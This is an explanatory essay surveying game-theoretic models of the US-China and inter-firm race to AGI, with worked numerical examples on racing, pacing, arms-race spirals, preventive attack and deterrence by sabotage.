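*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose once, at the same time, whether to develop AI at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. One country is certain to build AGI first and receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives, where c represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

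These are the average payoffs to one country. The other country's are the mirror image.

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If its rival keeps to baseline, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c by accelerating (the top left cell subtracted from the one below it). The product (0.5 − x)(A − B) is the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much better winning is than losing. If this product is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is less than c, the game is a coordination game, and a country prefers to hold back if its rival does.

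If the rival accelerates, both cells in the right-hand column contain −c, so accelerating is better by (0.5 − x)(A − B) however large c is. In this game, fear of disaster can therefore give a country a reason to hold back only if its rival holds back too.

Abraham and colleagues apply this to the United States and China. If both governments think the prize outweighs the risk, they will race even though they agree. If both think the risk is greater, they can hold back together, provided each can check what the other is doing.

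### When the countries disagree

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries make the same assessment of the benefits and risks, and they leave differing perceptions for future work. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts had already pointed out in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019) that teams may perceive the risk of disaster differently and that those who think it low will skip safety measures more often.

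The following example, constructed for this reference, uses RAND's payoffs with invented numbers: A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The threshold (0.5 − x)(A − B) is then 0.2 × 60, or 12. The table shows a country's expected payoff from each combination of choices, depending on its estimate of c.

| Estimate of c | Both hold back | It accelerates alone | Both accelerate | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
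| 5 | 70 | 77 | 65 | 53 |
| 8 | 70 | 74 | 62 | 50 |
| 20 | 70 | 62 | 50 | 38 |
| 30 | 70 | 52 | 40 | 28 |

Suppose one country is worried and puts c at 30, while its rival is relaxed and puts c at 5. The relaxed country accelerates because it expects 77 from doing so and only 70 from joint restraint. The worried country anticipates this and follows, because it expects 40 from following and 28 from holding back alone. Both countries race, even though the worried one would much prefer that both held back.

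If both countries accepted an estimate of 20, restraint would be stable, since neither would give up 70 to get 62. Racing would be stable too, because a country that expected its rival to accelerate would still prefer 50 to 38. If both accepted an estimate of 8, both would race, and the worried country would no longer want to hold back even if its rival did. The estimate they agree on therefore matters as much as whether they agree. They also do not need to agree exactly. If one put c at 15 and the other at 30, both estimates would be above the threshold, and each country would hold back if it expected the other to.

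The estimate also determines how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it does better by holding back too. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, restraint is the better choice when q × c is more than 12. With c at 20, it must be more than 60 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. This threshold falls to 40 per cent when c is 30 and to 10 per cent when c is 120. Raising a shared estimate from 20 to 120 would make joint restraint far less fragile, even though it is an equilibrium at both values.

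Two governments with the same forecast can have different values of c, because c is the probability of a disaster multiplied by how bad it would be. Suppose both accept a 10 per cent chance of disaster, but one rates the disaster as a loss of 200 and the other as a loss of 80. Their values of c would be 20 and 8, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

Beliefs about the prize can change the result in the same way. If both countries believed the winner would take everything, so that A was 300 and B was zero, the threshold would rise to 60, and even the worried country would accelerate. If they thought the loser could copy most of the winner's gains, so that B was 80, the threshold would fall to 4, and even the relaxed country would be willing to hold back. Evidence that rivals copy AI advances quickly could therefore encourage restraint as much as evidence of danger could.

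Beliefs about dates matter as well. In a second version of the RAND game, the countries invest round after round, and AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. Meanwhile they earn ordinary returns from AI. If each country picks a pace and keeps to it, joint restraint is stable when

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < r,

where r is the ordinary return per round from joint caution minus the return from accelerating alone. For the relaxed country, the part in square brackets is 12 − 5, or 7. If AGI has an even chance of arriving each round, caution must pay at least 7 more per round to hold that country back. If the chance is only one in ten, an extra 0.8 is enough. But a distant AGI helps restraint only if caution is the better business. Where hurrying earns more in the meantime, countries that expect AGI to be remote may hurry even if they fear it.

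### Whether one racer creates all the danger

The worried country's decision to follow its rival depends on the RAND game's debatable assumption that a single accelerating country creates the whole cost c, even if the cautious country builds AGI first. Under this assumption, the worried country adds no danger by joining the race. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one.

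If a second racer does add to the expected harm, a country facing a racing rival will hold back when the added harm is more than 12. The worried country estimates the expected harm at 30, so it would hold back alone if its own participation raised that harm by more than 40 per cent. The relaxed country would still accelerate, so there would be one racer instead of two.

Alternatively, suppose the harm occurs only if the country that wins had rushed. A lone racer wins 70 per cent of the time, so the expected harm is 70 per cent of c. The threshold for joint restraint rises from 12 to about 17. Above a new threshold of 40, a country holds back whatever its rival does, so one that put c at 50 would hold back even if its rival raced. The results of the main example still hold, though some of the margins are thin. With c at 30, the worried country expects 40 from racing if its rival races and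 37 from holding back. With a shared estimate of 20, joint restraint is worth 70 to each country and cheating is worth 68.

The relaxed country races under all three assumptions, and only the worried country's response changes. Persuading the relaxed country therefore looks more valuable than alarming the worried one further, at least when the two are evenly matched.

### Four strategic worlds

Real competitors are rarely evenly matched. Roussel and colleagues add a gap in ability between a frontrunner and a laggard, and make the risk of catastrophe depend on how safely the winner acted. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both sides lose C. If a state that pauses wins, there is no risk of catastrophe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. These quantities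 determine which of four "worlds" the two states are in.

In Safe Harmony, both states fear catastrophe enough to pause. In Preemption, both race because each fears its rival's victory more than disaster. Trust is a coordination game, so the states may both pause or both race. In Subversion, only the laggard races. The frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway and has little to gain from taking risks, and its pause gives the laggard the best chance to overtake.

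The table below shows where these worlds begin, calculated from the formulas in the paper's appendix. It covers a contest in which the winner takes everything (W = 1) and small differences in ability matter a great deal. The clear lead would give the frontrunner an 88 per cent chance of winning if both sides behaved alike.

| Cost of catastrophe, C | Evenly matched | Clear lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
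| 2 | Both pause or both race | Only the laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

In the row where C is 2, the states agree completely about the danger but act differently because of their positions. By racing, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, which it considers worth the added risk. The frontrunner knows this and still prefers to pause. The same shared forecast would give evenly matched rivals a chance of restraint, but here it would produce a one-sided race. The race would stop only if the estimate of C were higher or the prize were smaller.

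Uncertainty about the technology makes restraint easier in this model, because cutting corners does less to secure victory when the race is less predictable. If the paper's measure of uncertainty doubles, evenly matched states can sustain a joint pause once C reaches about 0.8, rather than 1.6, and each would pause regardless of the other once C reaches 2.2, rather than 8.9. A forecast that made both governments more confident about how to build superintelligence could therefore encourage them to race, even if it didn't change their estimate of the danger.

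If racing carried a 5 per cent risk, in line with the survey medians, instead of 15 per cent, evenly matched states would need a C of about 2.9 before a joint pause could last. The model's assumptions also favour pausing. Roussel and colleagues describe the pause as a moratorium on superintelligence, but in their equations somebody still wins the prize, safely, after both sides pause. A frontrunner asked to give up superintelligence for decades, or altogether, would sacrifice much more.

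Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective quantity and leave unequal beliefs about it to later research. They think that expert warnings, opinion polls and new safety institutes show that the perceived cost is rising. Even if they are right, a rise among researchers and voters helps only if the people on both sides who choose between racing and pausing also come to see the cost as higher.

### The trust dilemma, and the pull of the prize

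Abraham and colleagues leave open how c compares with the prize. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma depends on the claim that c must be very large if the prize is very large. They make no estimate of their own and start from premises that supporters of racing already accept, namely that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first.

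Such an advantage requires a sudden leap in ability. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep pace or step in before the leader finished. But developers would also be most likely to lose control of their AI during a sudden leap, and the pressure of a race would leave them less time to prepare. Because rivals would also have reason to attack, Katzke and Futerman see only three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, but this contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. The state might keep its project secret, but that is probably impossible for a project of such enormous size. Or its rivals might still hope to win, in which case the state can't count on winning.

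Each state then needs assurance that the other is holding back. Inspections could provide it without changing the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman are less confident in public promises, because no penalty for breaking one could matter much to a state that thought its survival was at risk.

The argument works best against people who want to race for the sake of security. A government that wanted to dominate others could reject the premise about survival, and one that was confident of controlling its machines could reject the estimate of danger. If winning safely has value W and disaster has value −D, a state whose rival holds back should also hold back once the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 per cent if the state considers disaster nine times as bad as winning safely is good, and 50 per cent if it considers disaster only as bad as winning safely is good.

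Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of how tamper-resistant AI chips could support treaties, show that the stability of an agreement is sensitive to the value of winning. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of both losing the race and catastrophe at zero. Cooperation is then stable if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the chance that the first state to cheat wins, is below 1. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a state would need to be at least 74 per cent sure of winning before it cheated if victory were worth 1.5, but only 56 per cent sure if victory were worth 2. Aarne and Petrie add that states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI. This would make cheating more tempting, because losing the race would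 be less bad than catastrophe.

Aschenbrenner, who expects a small lead to be decisive, dismissed hopes for a safety treaty as "fanciful" in a passage reproduced in a blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. His view has a formal counterpart in Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan supposes that the race is already under way and that each side must decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of catastrophe and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

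- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and deploying first is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. Suppose V is 50, π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 200. Deploying first then has an expected value of −10, and letting the rival go first has an expected value of −40. Both sides would be better off if AGI were never built, but each still prefers to go first. If D were 2,000, the values would be −370 and −400, still 30 apart. Tan calls the range of values in which both sides prefer to go first, despite being worse off than without AGI, the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as D rises.

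Rivals have more reason to race when each thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe. If each side gives its own AGI an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60 per cent, each also expects to reduce the danger by deploying first. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium". It equals D, the harm from a catastrophe, multiplied by the difference between the two chances, so it is 40 when D is 200 and 400 when D is 2,000. Two rivals who agreed that a catastrophe would be immense, but who each trusted only themselves to avoid one, would therefore have more reason to hurry than two who thought it would be minor. A shared forecast of danger would need to include some agreement about whose methods were safe.

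D cancels in Tan's model just as c does in the right-hand column of the RAND game, where the rival accelerates. The two models differ on whether the rival might still hold back. Tan says that RAND describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the rival's acceleration is the default. His result depends on that premise. If one side's stopping could lead the other to stop too, waiting would no longer mean letting the rival deploy, and D would matter again.

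### Stopping a race that has begun

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Amodei agreed that such a pause would be better for the world but thought it would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and then models two firms that are already racing. Each advance raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and a firm that stops cannot start again.

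If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point at which a firm would choose to stop if its rival stayed where it was. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too, a possibility that Tan's model excludes. But if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, neither can count on a timely response. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium, and it ends in certain disaster.

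Fudenberg and Koh next allow each firm to suspect that the other is a type that will never stop. They study the case in which both firms would like to stop immediately if they could do so together. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can also do harm at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm may be tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

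### Pacing instead of stopping

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. A firm that slows down can speed up again, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same two economists, models this kind of reversible slowdown. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, and safety work advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's AI stays at or below the level that safety work has reached. Above that level, the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as the gap widens. Pacing means that the firms advance together at speed g, which keeps their AI at the highest safe level.

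A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β, which is smaller. Since the hazard may rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing just as costly. Its size determines which behaviour can last:

- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing can last. This cut-off is the extra growth that both firms enjoy when they race together instead of pacing, so with a lower hazard they both prefer to race.
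- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Each firm paces if it expects the other to, and races if it expects a race.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. A firm with a small lead would gain by waiting at the edge of safety while its rival caught up, even if it expected the race to resume.

With α at 2 and β at 1, values that the paper uses in its illustrations, the cut-offs are as follows.

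| Speed of safety work, g | Only racing | Racing or pacing | Pacing, but not constant racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
| 0.9 | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

A constant hazard of 0.3 means about a 26 per cent chance of disaster in each period spent above the safe level. Two firms that agreed on this figure would race if safety work moved at half the maximum speed, but could not sustain constant racing if it moved at nine-tenths, because pacing reduces growth only slightly when safety work is fast. Firms would therefore need to share a forecast of progress in safety as well as an estimate of the danger. Patient firms also have more reason to pace, because they give more weight to the higher risks that come later in a race.

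In the middle range, a slightly lower payoff from slowing down can be enough to keep a race going. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a slight lead faces a rival that will race regardless. Per unit of the firm's initial profit, racing on is worth 0.3448 and slowing for a while is worth 0.3396, a difference of about 1.5 per cent. Both firms would do better if they slowed down together, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

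Firms that delay pacing can also lose the incentive to do it. Systems already above the safe level keep creating risk during a pause, and the further ahead they are, the longer safety work needs to catch up. Past a certain distance, firms that would have paced from a safe starting point prefer to keep racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and still expose them to danger. If two companies came to share an alarming forecast only after their systems had far outrun safety research, the forecast might therefore come too late to change what they did.

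### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

So far, each firm in the model can see how advanced its rival's AI is. In practice, AI companies use new systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed.

The threat of a race sustains pacing. Each firm keeps to the safe speed until it sees the other exceed it, and then races. With a detection lag of L units of time, a firm that cheats can develop at full speed for that long before anyone notices, gaining a lead of L × (1 − g). Its rival can then race but can't close the gap, since both are moving at top speed. A longer lag therefore means a larger lead and a greater temptation to cheat.

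The more dangerous firms think racing is, the longer the lag they can tolerate in seeing each other's work. If the hazard is below the lower cut-off, firms cannot sustain pacing, however short the lag. If it is above the upper cut-off, they can sustain it with any lag. Between the two, they can sustain it only up to a maximum lag. With α at 2, β at 1, g at 0.5 and the paper's discount rate of 3, that maximum is about 0.6 periods when the hazard is a constant 0.9, and less than 0.1 when it is 0.6. If a period were a year, these would be about seven months and about one month. Firms that think the danger is moderate therefore need to see each other's work much sooner than firms that think it is severe. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research.

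Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. The firms in this model care about disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to pace.

### What the models leave out

Each of these models has two players, while the real contest involves several American companies, several Chinese ones and at least two governments. Extra competitors probably make restraint harder. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that agree about the danger and divide limited resources between speed and safety. If there are more than a critical number of firms, they all race, even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Splitting the same total resources among more firms also raises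 both overall speed and the risk of disaster in the model, because each firm shifts resources from safety to speed.

Treating a country as a single actor hides disagreement within it. Roussel and colleagues give the example of American parties competing for the presidency every four years, which may lead a government to choose what helps it at the next election over what would be best according to its own long-term forecast. A country may have no single estimate of c, or its estimate may change when the government does.

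The players can also do little except choose a speed. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds sabotage. In its simplest game, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each sabotages the other instead. Powerful new weapons and the option of striking first make the rivalry even less stable. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding existential and systemic risks that build up over time. As in RAND's earlier game, a sufficiently large common danger can change the outcome, but Root's results suggest that restraint requires resisting the temptation to sabotage or strike first as well as the temptation to go faster.

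The players in these models know the payoffs and the hazard from the start, so an accident or a failed safety test cannot change their minds. Tan argues that smaller disasters would not slow a race, because the winner would still take everything. Abraham and colleagues mention that accidents caused by haste could instead provoke a public backlash and make the hasty country lose its lead. The sceptics and worried forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023 disagreed about whether society would respond in time, a similar question that none of these models can settle.

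Finally, a country in these games usually knows what its rival stands to gain and lose. A real government would have to guess, and it might not realize that its rival was just as worried.

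## Fear of what a rival believes: arms races and preventive attack

Two governments can both prefer joint restraint and still race, because neither knows how the other sees the choice. A government that thinks its rival might arm regardless may arm as a precaution, and a rival that expects this may arm too. Similar uncertainty can lead to an attack when a state that fears being overtaken has to act on a rough estimate of its rival's progress.

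### How a small suspicion spreads

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two countries that decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Building costs a country *c*, and brings a small gain, *µ*, if the other country has not built. A country that stays unarmed while its rival builds loses *d*, which is larger than any possible value of *c*. These are the payoffs to one country:

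| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −*c* | *µ* − *c* |
| Do not build | −*d* | 0 |

A country whose cost of building is above *µ* would not build if it were sure that its rival wouldn't. A country whose cost is below *µ* builds regardless of what its rival does. Each government knows its own cost but not its rival's. Outsiders find the cost hard to estimate because it depends on more than the money spent, such as the prestige a leader would gain from the weapon or the other goals the money could have served.

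In an example invented for this report, *d* is 100, *µ* is 4, and *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 80. Five per cent of governments then have costs below 4 and are determined to build, while the other 95 per cent want peace.

A government that thinks its rival will build with probability *p* does better by building if its own cost is below *µ* + *p*(*d* − *µ*), which here is 4 + 96*p*. A 5 per cent risk puts this limit at 8.8, so governments with costs between 4 and 8.8 will build as a precaution, although they would have preferred peace. They make up another 6 per cent of all governments, which raises the risk that a rival builds to 11 per cent. The higher risk raises the limit again, and more governments build.

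| Step in the reasoning | Chance that the rival builds | Cost below which building is the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8.8 |
| 2 | 11% | 14.6 |
| 3 | 18% | 21.5 |
| 4 | 27% | 29.8 |
| 5 | 37% | 39.7 |
| 6 | 50% | 51.7 |
| 7 | 65% | 66.0 |
| 8 | 82% | 83.2 |

No government has a cost above 80, so by the eighth step every government builds. The leaders reason through all of these steps before anyone has built anything. This makes an arms race certain, even though there is a 90 per cent chance that both governments wanted peace.

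Baliga and Sjöström find that the fear spreads to every government, however small *µ* is, if *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost *c*. Here *F*(*c*) is the share of governments with costs below *c*. They call this the multiplier condition. It fails when few governments are close to wanting the weapon. If 5 per cent would build regardless and nearly all the others had costs between 60 and 80, a 5 per cent risk would lead almost no other government to build, and peace could last. A race would still be possible, because every government would build if it were certain that its rival would.

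Private forecasts of AI could have the same effect as private costs. A government that expected a safe and permanent victory would race whatever its rival did, while one that expected to lose control of its AI would hold back unless it was almost sure that its rival was racing. Experts' forecasts vary so much that neither Washington nor Beijing could easily rule out the other holding any view between these two.

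The comparison is imperfect because Baliga and Sjöström assume that the two countries' costs are unrelated, whereas forecasts of AI depend partly on evidence everyone can see. But Baliga and Sjöström expect their result to hold even if a common factor influences both countries' costs, as long as the costs still differ enough. Partial agreement about AI might therefore not stop the fear from spreading.

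The spread requires each side to be unsure of the other's cost. If everyone knew that one country's cost was 50, that country would face only the original 5 per cent risk and could safely hold back. Its rival would know this and could hold back too, unless it was determined to build. A government that could prove its reluctance to race might therefore prevent a race without learning what its rival thought.

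### What talks can achieve

Even a government planning to arm has reason to tell its rival that it wants peace, because every government in this model is better off if its rival stays unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström show that if tougher governments announce that they are tough and the rest announce that they are peaceful, talks fail completely and an arms race is certain to follow.

They find a less obvious pattern that works. Before choosing, each government sends one of two messages, Dove or Hawk. Governments with high costs say Dove and mean it. Governments with very low costs also say Dove, hoping to catch their rival unarmed. Those in between say Hawk, because they most want to match their rival's choice, and after a Hawk message they know what the rival will do.

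If both governments say Hawk, neither builds, because each has shown that it is not one of the most aggressive governments, which would have said Dove. If only one says Hawk, both build. If both say Dove, sincere governments hold back and insincere ones build. Sincere governments will take this risk as long as insincere ones are rare enough. The Hawk message helps by keeping the governments in the middle out of the group that says Dove, where their precautions would have spread the fear.

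With the numbers above, 64 per cent of governments would be sincere doves, 17 per cent hawks and 19 per cent insincere doves. Neither side would build in 44 per cent of encounters, both would build in 32 per cent, and one would build alone in 24 per cent. Without talks, both would always build. If *µ* were 0.27, so that about one government in 300 was determined to build, neither side would build in 77 per cent of encounters and both would build in 7 per cent. As *µ* approaches zero, the chance of peace approaches certainty.

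Even when such a pattern exists, talks can fail, because both sides may ignore everything they hear or follow another pattern of informative messages that keeps the peace only about half the time. When talks work, some sincere governments get cheated, because an aggressive government would never reveal itself. A rival's statement that it fears uncontrolled AI is therefore weak evidence of what it will do, though exchanging such statements can help if governments determined to race are rare.

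Talks don't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would arm whatever the other did. Baliga and Sjöström warn that a decision about war may be a prisoner's dilemma if both sides think striking first brings a large advantage.

### Why states fight when they could bargain

War destroys things that both sides value, so rivals should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the stronger has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 60 to the stronger state and 20 to the weaker one, so any division that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80 is better for both than war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, identifies two main reasons why rational leaders may fail to agree on such a division.

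One explanation for war is that leaders have private information and reason to misrepresent it. A state knows more than its rival about its own forces and its willingness to fight. But it can get a better deal by exaggerating both, so its rival has reason to doubt what it says. The other explanation is that states may be unable to commit to a bargain. A rising state could promise to share its future gains, but it would be tempted to take everything once it was strong enough. A declining state that foresees this may fight while it still can. Fearon therefore attributes preventive war to the lack of a believable promise, not to the shift in power alone.

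*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, applies both answers to a race for superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any state finishes building it. The post treats commitment as the more serious problem. A shared forecast would not solve it and might make it more obvious, because two governments that expected the first superintelligence to be unbeatable would also agree that nobody could hold its owner to a promise.

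*War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin landed on heads. Both conditions could be present in an AI race that never led to an attack.

### Can both sides expect to win?

According to the "mutual optimism" argument, which the historian Geoffrey Blainey made famous, wars begin when both sides think they will gain more by fighting than by negotiating. For instance, each might put its own chance of victory at 70 per cent. They cannot both be right, but if neither knows what the other knows, both estimates may look reasonable.

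Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that rational leaders could not go to war because of mutual optimism alone. They give the example of two players, Alice and Bob, who each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree, they bet on who rolled higher, and each pays a small fee.

If Alice ignores what Bob knows, she will want to bet on a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob would also bet only on a 4 or more, so if he accepts, the best Alice can do with a 4 is tie, and she should bet only on a 5 or 6. Bob reasons the same way, so a 5 is a bad bet too. That leaves only 6s, which would tie, and in a tie both players lose their fee. Neither should bet, whatever they roll. Similarly, an enemy's willingness to fight should make a confident leader wonder what the enemy knows.

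Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation for War*, reply that this result depends on letting either side impose a peaceful settlement, even on an opponent who would rather fight. They think mutual optimism can cause war between rational states once a model includes realistic bargaining. When a state does not know how strong its opponent is, a larger demand brings more if the opponent accepts, but the opponent is more likely to refuse and fight. They argue that a rational state may accept some risk of war for the chance of a better deal.

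Fey and Ramsay's assumption that war needs both sides' consent is the most doubtful part of their argument when applied to AI, because one side can sabotage the other without its consent. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that when one side can start a war alone, war can occur even if only that side is optimistic.

Their argument also requires leaders to learn from each other's confidence. They extend it to some leaders who reason imperfectly or start from different beliefs, but the forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk changed their minds less than Alice and Bob do. A leader who thinks a rival has misunderstood AI may learn nothing from the rival's willingness to fight over it.

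### Attacking on an estimate

A state considering a preventive attack has to judge how close its target is to a decisive capability. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, note that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make. If a rival can see those investments perfectly, its threat of preventive war deters them and peace lasts. If it cannot, a state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result only when it is too late to prevent. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence of a secret program.

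Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that develops a nuclear weapon over time while a rival sees its progress imperfectly. Unless the two reach a deal, the rival waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Because chance affects both how fast the programme advances and when the rival finds out, the rival may attack a programme that was not close to success or discover the weapon too late. Bas and Coe report that in real cases the progress of nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of it, explain most of what happened between the two sides.

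In their model, better monitoring can also encourage a state to seek the bomb. This need not contradict Debs and Monteiro, whose peaceful result requires perfect transparency, because better monitoring may still be far from perfect. AI programmes are only partly visible. Outsiders can see large data centres being built and estimate how many chips they hold, but they cannot easily see what the chips are doing or how good the algorithms are.

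A hypothetical example shows how a difference in estimates could cause an attack. A state expects to lose 100 if its rival's AI comes to dominate it, and 20 if it attacks the rival's programme now and ends the danger. It does better by attacking if it puts the chance of dominance above 20 per cent, and it puts that chance at 30 per cent. The rival's leader puts the chance at 5 per cent and assumes the other state does too, which would mean that the state expects to lose 5 by waiting and 20 by attacking. The leader therefore thinks an attack would be irrational and offers no reassurance, even if inspections would have lowered the worried state's estimate to 10 per cent and prevented the attack.

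If both states accepted the leader's estimate, neither would have a motive to attack. If both accepted 30 per cent, the leader would at least see the danger, but could avert it only with an offer that the other state believed. If both accepted 90 per cent, the worried state would be willing to lose almost 90 to stop the programme.

### Three ways to discourage an attack

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines how a race to AGI might lead to conflict. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned its papers. The contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI poorly, but two of them disagree about whether faster development would make the world safer. In his chapter, the political scientist Karl Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack into protection,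 threats of retaliation and reassurance. Each would change a different number in the example above.

| Change to the example | Chance of dominance above which attack is the better choice |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Protection leaves the attack only an even chance of ending the danger | 40% |
| The threat of retaliation raises the cost of attacking from 20 to 60 | 60% |
| Sharing technology cuts the loss from the rival's dominance from 100 to 40 | 50% |

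Protection, retaliation and reassurance all have weaknesses. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can target whatever is left exposed, including power supplies, software and researchers. The threat of retaliation won't deter a state that expects its cyberattack or sabotage to remain secret, although Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. Reassurance is difficult because a state's reputation changes slowly. The three can also conflict, because a government that protects its AI programme from attack can't also offer the programme's vulnerability as proof of good intentions.

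Mueller doubts that China would necessarily want to attack. Its leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case they would want to spy on those companies and have little reason to stop them. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. With either belief, they would expect to lose less if an American company succeeded. An American planner who assumed that China's leaders saw AGI as decisive would then be preparing for an attack that China did not intend.

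### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. If any state sought sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, strikes on data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction. A state that expected sabotage would have little to gain by racing to dominate the others.

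The proposal depends on rivals recognising much the same threshold for an attack. In the example above, one side thinks the danger already justifies an attack and the other thinks it is nowhere near that point, so the leader could cross its rival's threshold without knowing it. Deterrence would also fail if a government dismissed superintelligence as fantasy, because it would not threaten anyone over it and a state that wanted to dominate could carry on undisturbed.

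Governments could state the threshold openly. Mueller accepts that explicit red lines make threats more believable, but they also show an opponent how far it can safely go, and leaders dislike giving up their freedom to decide later. With AI, it is also difficult to know when a rival has reached the line, because outsiders will probably struggle to measure progress towards AGI.

In his chapter, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage would allow a coalition to threaten force in extreme cases, but only against a state that had violated agreed safety and security standards. The preventive wars he fears would arise partly from the lack of such standards. On this view, governments must agree in advance what counts as a violation and have some way to check for one, even if they disagree about exactly how likely disaster is. Deterrence by sabotage would then require much of the same cooperation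 as a treaty.

Mueller also argues that mutual vulnerability reassures rivals only if they believe they could do enough damage to stop the leader. The American AI industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs to several private companies, so making it vulnerable enough would be difficult both physically and politically. Retaliation in kind might not deter a state that is losing the race either. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who would happily give up a rook to take a queen, because it might accept the destruction of its own AI programme if it could destroy the leader's.

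### Would faster progress bring clarity?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what anyone else can do. She draws on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which measures a state takes to protect itself look threatening to other states, especially when those states cannot tell defence from offence. AI makes this worse because rivals cannot easily observe one another's progress. Getting through this period faster, and openly enough for the main actors to follow one another's progress, would leave less time for mistakes.

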